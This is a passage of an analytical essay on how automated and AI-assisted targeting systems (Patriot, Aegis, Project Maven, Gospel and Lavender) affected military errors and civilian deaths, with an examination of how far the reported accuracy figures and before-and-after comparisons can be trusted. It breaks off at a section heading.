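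On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions, because its flight path fitted the criteria for one. The transponder check that should have identified the Tornado as friendly did not correct the error. On 2 April Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed the pilot, after the system again misclassified an aircraft as an incoming missile.

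Mistaking an aircraft for a missile is dangerous partly because it leaves the crew little time to discover the error. Operators can radio an unknown aircraft, ask a neighbouring unit or wait, but they have only seconds to respond to a missile heading for their battery, and hesitation could kill everyone there. The software's classification therefore largely determined the crew's decision before the display offered them a choice. US Army guidance from 2002 warned that the time for a decision was very limited once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile.

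The same Army guidance made Patriot's automatic mode the default, so the system would fire unless a person stopped it. But Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. A rule requiring human approval would not have helped in those cases, because the crew had given it.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. Kahn and colleagues report that it used the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which harm occurs when holes in several layers of protection line up. Some of the failures were human and some were mechanical. The board criticised the way the Army operated Patriot, and the system's protocols, displays and software, as badly suited to the mission. Critics of the training thought operators drilled set responses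 instead of practising judgement. Patriot also had a reputation for success from the 1991 Gulf War. Operators came to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for 35 years, emphasized training. Breaking Defense quotes his conclusion that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if humans are nominally in control. Hawley placed such systems in a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and full, reliable automation. Their operators do too little to stay in practice but still have to notice the rare cases in which the machine is wrong.

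More experience alone does not solve the problem. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias*, which also links the Patriot shootdowns to automation bias, cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss what the automation failed to report. Hawley's argument still holds if training means practice in questioning the system, but years of watching it work correctly may make operators less likely to question it.

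### How the Navy and the Army organised control

In their study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita chose Aegis and Patriot because the two systems can do nearly the same things. At the lowest setting of either system, a person identifies each contact from its position, speed, transponder reply and electronic emissions. Operators can have the software identify contacts instead, or have it pick out threats for a person to engage. At the highest setting, the system engages threats by itself within preset limits unless someone intervenes.

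According to the CSET comparison, the difference lay in what each service taught people to do with these settings. The Navy favoured human decisions. Several qualified sailors helped identify a contact, and they could do so even in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the transponder equipment could malfunction and told sailors that their training would never end. The Army relied more on the machine, with automatic engagement as the default and drills that rewarded speed. Both services have used their systems for decades and have killed people by mistake, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is free of risk.

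The comparison is a limited test of organisation because it rests on a few accidents 15 years apart, and the missions differed. Patriot crews had to be ready for ballistic missiles, against which slow human identification may be useless. If the Army had copied the Navy's procedures, it might have avoided shooting down the Tornado but lost a base to a missile.

The Navy's approach did not always favour caution either. Under the 1991 manual, sailors were to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct transponder reply came back. Leaving the decision to people does little to protect an airliner if their instructions are to treat a doubtful contact as hostile. Three colleagues on the Vincennes supported the petty officer's report of a descent, but Crowe was not sure that they had reached that belief separately, so they may not have been independent checks.

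### Crews without the systems

On 3 July 1988 two other American ships were close enough to give a rough idea of what a crew without Aegis might have done. USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the same airliner with older equipment. Its captain judged that the aircraft was not a threat because its course would not bring it close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, it was emitting no radar signals, and earlier flights had behaved in the same way. Two of his crew recalled judging it to be an Iranian pilgrimage flight, although the officer they said they had told did not remember this. The captain's reference to F-14s suggests that he reached the right decision without needing to know that the aircraft was an airliner.

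But the Sides was in a much easier position, because it was not in the gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it. The USS Elmer Montgomery was in the battle, and its radar never detected the airliner. With only the Montgomery's radar, Rogers would probably not have fired on Flight 655 at ten miles, because he would not have known that anything was there. He would not have detected a real attacker either. An Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake in May 1987, and Rogers had that attack in mind when he fired.

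Compared with a human-only chain, Aegis probably reduced the risk of missing an attack and allowed the crew to make a mistake that a less capable ship could not have made. Fogarty observed that the Navy's weapons could reach targets at longer range, and often react faster, than its sensors could evaluate them. The long-range radar normally gives the crew time for judgement, but Crowe noted that this advantage shrinks close to an airfield on land. Flight 655 was only 47 miles away when it took off.

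The error rate is hard to estimate. More than 1,000 commercial flights a week crossed the Persian Gulf area, so more than 5,000 would have crossed it in the five weeks the Vincennes had been there, and the ship shot down one. No inquiry examined the airliners that it tracked and left alone. Most of those were easy cases, though, and a better denominator would be aircraft that flew straight at a ship in combat and did not answer its warnings. There were few of those, and some were hostile. Less than three months earlier, on 18 April 1988, the signs that misled Rogers had pointed to a real threat, when the cruiser USS Wainwright fired on and damaged an Iranian fighter that kept closing without answering.

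Aegis's recordings also made the crew's mistake easier to establish afterwards. The first official account repeated what the crew believed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe told reporters that the aircraft had been diving, outside its air corridor, at more than 500 miles per hour. Within weeks, the recordings contradicted him on all three points. Without them, an inquiry would have been left with the testimony of several sailors who sincerely remembered a descent. Comparisons of accident reports from before and after such a system is introduced will therefore tend to find more documented human error afterwards, even if crews are making no more mistakes.

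The fair baseline for judging Patriot's automation depends on the target. Without automation, a crew has almost no chance of intercepting a ballistic missile, so the missile usually lands. Against aircraft, crews can identify targets themselves, and Patriot has a mode that lets them. The system's speed was worth the least against aircraft, and its mistakes there killed allied airmen.

Breaking Defense reports that two of the 11 Patriot launches in the 2003 campaign brought down allied aircraft, so at least 18 per cent of launches were at the wrong target. The rate at which Patriot mistook friendly aircraft for enemies is a separate figure that depends on how many allied flights the batteries tracked. If they tracked 10,000, for example, two shootdowns would give a false positive rate of 0.02 per cent. This rate matters to pilots, while the share of launches at wrong targets matters to a commander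 deciding whether to trust the next alert. Neither figure shows whether human crews would have done better, because that would require knowing how many allied aircraft crews using manual identification would have shot down in the same crowded sky.

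## Project Maven and the Somalia before-and-after comparison

Aegis and Patriot apply rules that programmers wrote. American command chains also began to use trained image classifiers with Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense launched in April 2017. The project's first head, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, wanted software to review drone video because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had produced far more than analysts could watch.

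Some of the people who built Maven also expected it to save lives. One of them, who had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011, told the journalist Katrina Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human" (Kraus, 2026, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book on the project). Most of the widely repeated figures that seem relevant to that claim measure something else.

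### From drone video to a targeting platform

The first Maven algorithms marked objects such as people and vehicles in drone footage. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), citing Manson's book, reports that developers trained them on thousands of hours of video from Somalia and that the military fielded them there, at Baledogle airbase, in December 2017. The special operations troops at the base found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later began using it sometimes, and during one raid an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. But Kraus notes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

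Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018. Google, an early partner, left the project after its employees protested, and Palantir went on to build the Maven Smart System, which is what most people now mean by "Maven". CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. The platform collects data feeds on one map; US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. Classifiers search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. An operator can then select the target, compare the aircraft or guns that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. The Pentagon's chief digital officer, Cameron Stanley, has said that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. Newer versions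 include language models that answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action. The United States used the system in its 2026 war with Iran.

Putting everything on one screen could prevent some errors. The gunship crew over Kunduz never received the file that showed the hospital, and a shared map might have displayed it. But a wrong label also reaches a weapon sooner and passes through fewer people. CSIS says the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about speed and staffing. When one officer described his own part to Manson, he said "Accept. Accept. Accept." to show how rapidly he agreed with the algorithm.

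### Twenty people and 2,000

The best-known figure in Maven's favour is that 20 people using it can do the work of 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The 2,000 were the staff of a cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and many consider that cell the most efficient in American history. According to CSET, the corps matched the best artillery firing efficiency in recent history with nearly 2,000 fewer soldiers.

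Accounts of the achievement differ on its date and its extent. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) places it in 2022, while CSIS attributes it to the exercises of 2023 and 2024. In *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars, a nonprofit that records civilian harm, relays a stronger claim from Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who then led the agency responsible for Maven's imagery work. He said that the small team had outperformed the 2003 cell.

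Every version of the comparison describes a gain in staffing and speed, but none gives the number of targets either team misidentified, so the small team could have made more mistakes, fewer or the same number. The baseline is a real war fought with 2003 tools, whereas the 20 people worked in an exercise about two decades later, so better networks and ordinary databases may account for much of the saving. Isolating the classifiers' contribution would require a second team using the same platform with the detections switched off.

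Cutting staff could lower or raise the error rate, because a cell of 20 has fewer handovers at which a warning can get lost but also fewer people who might object.

A senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, according to Wikipedia's *Project Maven*. That is 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. At the faster pace, his share of wrong decisions would have to fall by more than 60 per cent to keep him from making more mistakes per hour than he would without Maven.

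### The 60 per cent figure

Critics cite a different figure, Maven's accuracy in identifying objects. Military Times reports that Maven is correct about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its rate drops below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. It credits Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report, apparently Manson's feature from the end of February, which OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) excerpted. The feature opens with a test in the summer of 2020, when the software searched satellite images and prompted soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps to confirm that it had found a decommissioned tank. After they confirmed it, the software sent a message to a rocket launcher. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the corps's first experiment with the platform, in August 2020, "did not go especially well".

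Reports usually quote the percentages without the test conditions. Military Times does not give the number of images, the types of object, or how long the analysts had to look. Accounts of the low figure also conflict. Airwars links a drop below 30 per cent to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. Manson's book gives the figure for the first generation of models in new terrain and reports that accuracy sometimes fell below 10 per cent.

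Without those details, "60 per cent" is hard to interpret. If it is the share of real objects that the software labelled correctly, it leaves out how often the software detected an object where there was none. The finding that more than half of the early detections were wrong does count those errors, so both figures could be true of the same model.

The comparison also measures the machine and the analysts separately, although in practice analysts work with the machine. An analyst who reaches 84 per cent unaided might do better with the machine's prompts, or might start to accept wrong ones. The machine's apparent confidence would affect this. In a 2021 test of a different targeting system, which Military Times also describes, the US Air Force measured about 25 per cent accuracy, while the software's own confidence rating was 90 per cent.

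Much of the footage would also have gone unwatched without Maven. Suppose drones film 100 vehicles in a day and analysts have time to watch a quarter of the video. At 84 per cent accuracy they would identify 21 vehicles, while software that searched all of it at 60 per cent accuracy would identify 60. Modern War Institute (2026) makes the general point that algorithms can exceed people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy. The software is clearly better for finding vehicles to examine, but software used to decide whether a particular vehicle is a legitimate target should be compared with the analysts' 84 per cent accuracy.

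Maven's models have changed considerably since these measurements. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, where snow and tanks with missing turrets still caused errors. CSIS writes that the platform has improved dramatically "by all accounts" but gives no new accuracy rate. No comparable test of the current models appears to be public.

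### The vehicle at Barisha

Accurate object recognition would not have been enough to decide whether to strike a vehicle near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from an olive press. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat lost his right arm, and both his friends died. The US military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the American public broadcaster, but never released the results.

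If Barakat's account is right, the classifier correctly reported a vehicle. The error came from a person who, under pressure during a raid, treated the people in it as hostile, which an image of a car cannot show. Shabibi calls this an "AI-powered attack", which overstates the machine's part. The detection was still probably a necessary cause, because people in the command chain would presumably not have fired on a vehicle they had not noticed. If the vehicle had carried fighters coming to Baghdadi's aid, the same detection might have saved American lives.

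One Maven team member made the opposite argument about the 2021 Kabul drone strike, writing that the ten civilians it killed would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed putting AI on drone video. But the team in Kabul had no trouble seeing the car they struck. They mistook an aid worker for an attacker, and software that labels vehicles would not have identified the driver.

### Somalia before and after December 2017

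Single cases cannot show whether Maven raised or lowered civilian harm overall. Shabibi attempted a broader comparison in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, also published in The Intercept, in November 2026. He used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures in its summary of the Intercept article. The last row of the table is the second row divided by the first.

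| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |

Shabibi concluded there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He did not claim to have shown that Maven caused the increase. He named other likely factors and wrote that establishing AI's role across a large enough sample of cases is "nigh impossible", because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Palantir responded that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

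The larger number of strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes at the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike would have killed about 60 people. The rise in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The total can also rise while deaths per strike fall. With 153 strikes instead of 64, the rate would have had to fall by 58 per cent to keep the total at 25. The rate is the right measure for judging whether the strikes became more careful, but readers need the total to know what happened to Somali civilians.

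The obvious rival explanation is a change in the rules for strikes. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) notes that reported air strikes then rose sharply. Brian Castner of Amnesty told Democracy Now! that US forces had previously needed near certainty that they would harm no civilians, and that the new standard was reasonable certainty. According to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*, commanders could also now kill anyone they judged to be a member of al-Shabaab, the Islamist group fighting Somalia's government. Before that, they could usually attack only members who threatened the United States. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) describes how the administration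 also moved approval from the White House down the chain of command.

These changes alone would be enough to explain everything in the table. Broader target categories and easier approval mean more strikes, and a lower standard of certainty means more harm per strike. Some of that harm would not strictly be error, since a commander who accepts a greater risk to civilians may still hit the target he intended.

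Changes in the number of US strikes in Somalia fit changes in the rules for strikes better than they fit the spread of Maven. Mail & Guardian's *US war in Somalia kills civilians* (2019) reports 14 strikes in 2016, at least 35 in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018. The steepest proportional rise therefore came in 2017, when Maven was present only for the last few weeks. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* reports 219 strikes in Trump's first term and 51 in President Biden's four years, although Maven was spreading through the military under Biden. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth loosened the rules again in 2025, the number reached 124 in one year. International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026) reports that a spokeswoman for US Africa Command linked that rise to his directive.

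Maven may still have contributed to the deaths. Its purpose was to find more targets faster, and looser rules allowed strikes on more of the targets it found. The two causes may therefore have multiplied each other, in which case there is no single correct way to divide the deaths between them. However, the operators had disconnected the software at first, so Maven was in Somalia but not in use for part of the "after" period.

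The table also does not show that Maven failed to reduce harm. If the new rules alone would have raised deaths per strike from 0.39 to 0.70, and Maven brought them down to 0.52, the recorded figures would be the same. Shabibi is right that advocates have no evidence of a reduction here, but this kind of comparison could easily have missed one.

### How firm the counts are

The per-strike increase could also be due to chance. The reported shares correspond to about 9 harmful strikes before December 2017 and a little over 30 after. With so few, the share of harmful strikes would differ by at least this much roughly a quarter of the time, even if the underlying risk were the same in both periods.

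A single incident could shift the result. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) reports allegations by witnesses and a regional official that a drone strike on the village of Illimey killed five civilians in early December 2017. US Africa Command released no record of a strike on that date. Five deaths are a fifth of the "before" total, and the strike happened so close to the date dividing the two periods that moving that date slightly could put it in the other period.

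The choice of period matters even more, because a longer one can reverse the per-strike trend. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports that Airwars counted 67 US actions with at least 59 civilian deaths before Trump took office and 276 actions with at least 134 deaths under him. Total deaths more than doubled on that count too, but deaths per action fell from 0.88 to 0.49. The longer period starts in 2007 and includes a different kind of campaign, so it is not a better baseline for Maven.

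Strikes are also hard to attribute because several countries were bombing Somalia. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis of 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017, of which only 14 were "US supported". The appendix to *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) extracts 329 likely US strikes from Airwars' data, a quarter of which the US military had not claimed. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, a later tally, estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions since 2007. Shabibi's minimum for four years is 104, higher than Airwars' minimum for the whole campaign. Presumably he included strikes with weaker attribution, or Airwars has revised its records.

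Official data do not solve these problems, because the Pentagon told Congress that its operations in Somalia had caused no civilian casualties in 2017.

### Data that would separate the causes

Splitting the "before" period would improve the comparison. From April to November 2017, the new rules applied but Maven had not arrived, so those months are a better baseline for the software than the two full years, though they contain few strikes. Trump's directive also covered only parts of Somalia. Strikes elsewhere in the country could indicate what happened when Maven was available under the older rules, provided the terrain and kinds of target were similar.

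Because units received Maven at different times, researchers could make a stronger comparison, between units that had the software and units that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. If harm per strike changed when each unit started using it, whatever the date, a change in national policy would be an unlikely explanation.

Either approach needs a record for each strike of whether a Maven detection contributed and at which step, what standard of certainty applied, and who approved the attack. It also needs a record of the detections that people rejected, to show how many of the software's errors the command chain caught. Investigators would then have to visit both kinds of site equally often and, without knowing which strikes had involved AI, establish who died.

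The military may not keep such records. In February 2024 the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car, and the military later accepted responsibility for a civilian death. When Airwars asked whether AI was involved, a spokesperson first said there was no indication of it in the targeting process. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target. The agency that runs Maven's imagery work already attaches a standard disclosure to AI-generated intelligence products,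 so copying that label into each strike file might be enough to begin with.

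## Target recommendation systems in Gaza

Outsiders can seldom tell which American strikes involved Project Maven. More is public about two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, because officers who used them in Gaza described their work to journalists. Nearly all of them spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military rejects much of what they said. The war in Gaza began after militants led by Hamas, the Islamist group that ran the territory, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people and abducting around 240.

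### Gospel for structures, Lavender for people

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) describes Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) as a tool that combines large datasets and suggests which physical objects an analyst should research. The military first used it in an operation in 2021. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and found that Gospel draws on hundreds of predictive algorithms. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to conceal digging for buried rockets. A former officer said that such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a database of targets ready to be attacked.

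*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, gives the fullest account of Lavender and relies on six intelligence officers. They said that developers trained the software on data about known members of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for the same characteristics and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. According to the Post's sources, belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing address or phone number could raise a person's rating. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target. A separate program, Where's Daddy?, alerted them when a marked person entered the family home.

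Lavender had to infer membership of an armed group from behaviour that civilians share. Abraham's sources said it sometimes flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name as a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Someone who had worked with the team that trained the system said its examples of "Hamas operatives" included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on them would learn to treat some civil servants' calling patterns as signs of a militant.

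### Unnamed sources and official statements

*‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) reported the same claims in the Guardian on the day Abraham's article appeared. It used the same six testimonies, which Abraham had shared with the Guardian, so the two articles rest on the same evidence. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on a larger New York Times investigation, in which reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records. The table lists the evidence for each main claim.

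| Claim | Evidence | The military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel suggests structures to attack | Official statements and unnamed officers | Agrees, but says that an analyst must examine each suggestion |
| New targets in Gaza rose from 50 a year to 100 a day | Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, on the record | Says its tools do not generate targets on their own |
| Lavender scores people as likely militants | Unnamed sources of Abraham and The Washington Post | Denies it; calls Lavender a database |
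| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four of Abraham's six sources | Denies that there was a kill list |
| A sample check found 90 per cent accuracy | Abraham's unnamed sources | Gives no accuracy figure |
| An officer approved each name in about 20 seconds | One unnamed senior officer | Says that its rules require an independent examination |
| Officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike | A military order, which the New York Times verified with officers | Accepts that the rules changed, and says they were lawful |

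The dispute over what Lavender is may be partly about words. Sixteen of the New York Times' sources described databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them code-named Lavender. That is close to the military's own description, but a database can also store a score for each person. The IDF also denied to the Guardian that it used any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by "Colonel Yoav", who ran the AI centre of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. He described software that rated people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions.

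So there is official evidence that the Israeli military had a tool of this kind, but almost everything known about how officers used it during the war comes from unnamed sources. Human Rights Watch (2024) also had some material that the military had posted online, apparently by mistake, but wrote in a related statement, *Gaza*, that it had not been possible to document when and where the military used the tools. RUSI likewise writes in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that Abraham's claims cannot be checked without access to the systems.

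### What "90 per cent accurate" can mean

Abraham's sources said that, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged that the software had correctly linked 90 per cent of them to Hamas, and the army then approved its general use.

A figure like this can describe two very different systems. In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 adults, 40,000 are combatants, and the software correctly classifies 90 per cent of combatants and 90 per cent of non-combatants.

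| | Combatants | Non-combatants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 36,000 | 96,000 | 132,000 |
| Not flagged | 4,000 | 864,000 | 868,000 |
| Total | 40,000 | 960,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 36,000 of the 132,000 flags, or 27 per cent, are correct. Non-combatants outnumber combatants by 24 to 1, so wrongly flagging a tenth of them produces more false flags than correct ones. An official who heard "90 per cent accurate" and assumed that nine out of ten people on the list were combatants would be badly wrong.

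The 90 per cent figure may instead be the share of flagged people who are combatants. A list of 37,000 names would then contain 3,700 errors. The check that Abraham describes would have measured this share, because staff drew their sample from people the software had already selected. Critics who apply the 27 per cent figure to Lavender are therefore probably using the wrong calculation. To produce such a list from the invented population, the software would have to flag 33,300 of the 40,000 combatants and only 3,700 of the 960,000 non-combatants, clearing the other 99.6 per cent.

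The number of wrong names could still have been higher than 3,700. If the sample had 300 names, for example, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. The definition of a correct answer matters more than the sample size. The checkers reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also employed police officers and civil servants, so they could mark a name as correct even if the person was a civilian. They may also have relied on the same intelligence as the software and so repeated some of its mistakes.

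The result also applied only to the rating threshold then in use. One officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". B. also said that 37,000 was a peak, because the number depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence against them. If officers in the invented example lowered the threshold to add 10,000 names, half of them combatants, the number of errors would rise from 3,700 to 8,700, and the share of correct names would fall to 81 per cent.

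Strikes could also hit the wrong person even when Lavender had correctly identified a militant. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, whom the air force then bombed at home with his family. If the sample check covered only membership of Hamas, these errors came on top of the 10 per cent.

### Checks before a strike

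B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did "dozens of them every day". He listened to check that the voice on the phone was male, on the assumption that the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could detect that a phone had passed to a militant's wife, but not that it had passed to his son or that a man was a civil defence worker. Permission to attack then depended on an estimate of the harm to civilians.

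Other officers described practices that varied widely. The Post reported that vetting took from three minutes to five hours, and that at the start of the war the army cut the number of human intelligence sources needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two to one. Some soldiers attacked people with no corroboration. Kingsley reports that some units confirmed a target only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, according to three officers, a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF replied that this had never been policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did it.

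Both accounts could be true, because a written rule does not show what each unit did under pressure. On its page about the two systems, last updated in October 2026, the IDF mainly describes its regulations. It says the tools make analysis less prone to error, but gives no error rates with or without them. The Post's sources offer one direct comparison between software and a person, an internal audit that found a language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been. That result does not cover Lavender's ratings, but officers used software of this kind to process intercepted conversations.

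The military may have had enough staff for longer checks. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the "target factory", where many of the analysts had to vet recommendations. If 300 people had divided 37,000 names equally and spent an hour on each, they would have finished in under two weeks, working ten hours a day. This is only a rough estimate, because they also had to vet Gospel's recommendations and some of them were needed for other work. It suggests that the 20-second approvals were due more to the pace commanders wanted than to any fixed limit on human attention.

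### The limits that commanders chose

Kingsley's investigation puts much of the responsibility on orders that would have mattered with or without AI. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to attack Hamas fighters of any rank and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. Sometimes they could risk up to five civilian lives, and only rarely ten or more. Another order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total, and the leadership removed this limit two days later.

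The first of these orders preceded the general approval of Lavender by about two weeks. An attack on 10 October 2023 shows the effect the new rules could have without a recommendation system. Israeli intelligence had known of the target, the senior Islamic Jihad commander Shaldan al-Najjar, since at least 2014, when Israel bombed his home. Before the 2014 strike, officers telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, and everyone escaped, including al-Najjar. In 2023 Israel gave no warning, and a one-ton bomb killed him and 20 members of his family.

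A count of misidentifications would exclude most of those deaths, because the bomb killed the man it was meant for. It would also exclude the deaths of relatives that officers accepted when they struck a correctly identified junior militant. A more accurate version of Lavender would not have prevented these deaths. Even if a list of 1,000 junior militants contained no errors, a limit of 20 civilians per target would allow strikes that endanger up to 20,000 civilians.

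The software still mattered, because the order to attack fighters of any rank had little effect unless Israel could find them. B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and 11 officers and officials told the New York Times that the air force used up much of the old target bank within days. As with Maven in Somalia, looser rules and faster target-finding probably multiplied each other's effects.

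Officers also relied on a simple model to estimate how many civilians a strike would endanger. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone and internet use in each with pre-war levels to work out what share of residents remained. Officers then assumed that the same share had stayed in the building they planned to hit. If a building had housed 40 people and phone use in the area was down by three quarters, they would expect ten people inside. The model did not account for dead batteries, network failures or displaced families crowding into one house. Senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's estimates were badly wrong.

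A soldier told the Post that calling residents to see whether they were home would have been more accurate but much slower. Kingsley describes a case in which seven hours passed between the last check on a money changer's location and the strike. He had left, and the bomb killed two women. According to 11 officers, the military rarely tried to count civilian deaths afterwards, so it had little chance of learning how far off the estimates were.

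### Speed, scale and legal judgement

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), the legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo use the reports from Gaza to challenge the idea that a tool is harmless as long as a human approves its output. They focus on the duty to take precautions before an attack, which requires judgement about a particular target and the people near it. They argue that AI tools now influence which targets people identify, select and nominate, and so affect the decision before the legally responsible person considers it. Speed leaves that person less time. Scale adds more cases, each with some risk of system error, and cognitive biases make people less likely to notice the errors. The combination concerns Dorsey and Bo more than any single factor, because a person may still approve every strike but no longer exercise the judgement that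 the duty requires.

Some of the officers' testimony fits this argument. One told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and had only later seen it as a serious decision. The Post's sources said that reports to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander who wanted to be more careful with the software's suggestions could not have identified them.

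Abraham's sources said that the army told them to treat Lavender's output essentially as an order, which weakens the reported 20-second approvals as evidence of automation bias. An officer may follow such an instruction without believing that the software is reliable. In that case, training officers to question the software would not help much, but a rule requiring two sources might. Researchers have run experiments with Israeli personnel to test whether people defer to software without such an instruction.

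Defenders of the systems reply that people under this kind of pressure also make mistakes. B., one of many officers in mourning, had "more trust in a statistical mechanism than a soldier who lost a friend" two days earlier. A grieving analyst might well be too quick to identify someone as a militant. People can also make such mistakes without any algorithm, as the team behind the 2021 Kabul drone strike did when it misread a harmless man's daily activities. The IDF also says tools that bring scattered intelligence together help analysts avoid mistakes, which is plausible where the alternative is searching several databases by hand.

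This reply is a good answer to anyone who compares Lavender with an ideal analyst, but it does less to justify how the army reportedly used the system. B.'s argument supports using a machine alongside human judgment, whereas he described giving up nearly all of that judgment. The overload also came partly from the army itself, since five officers told the New York Times that many of their colleagues were encouraged to propose a certain number of targets each day.

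### Three possible baselines

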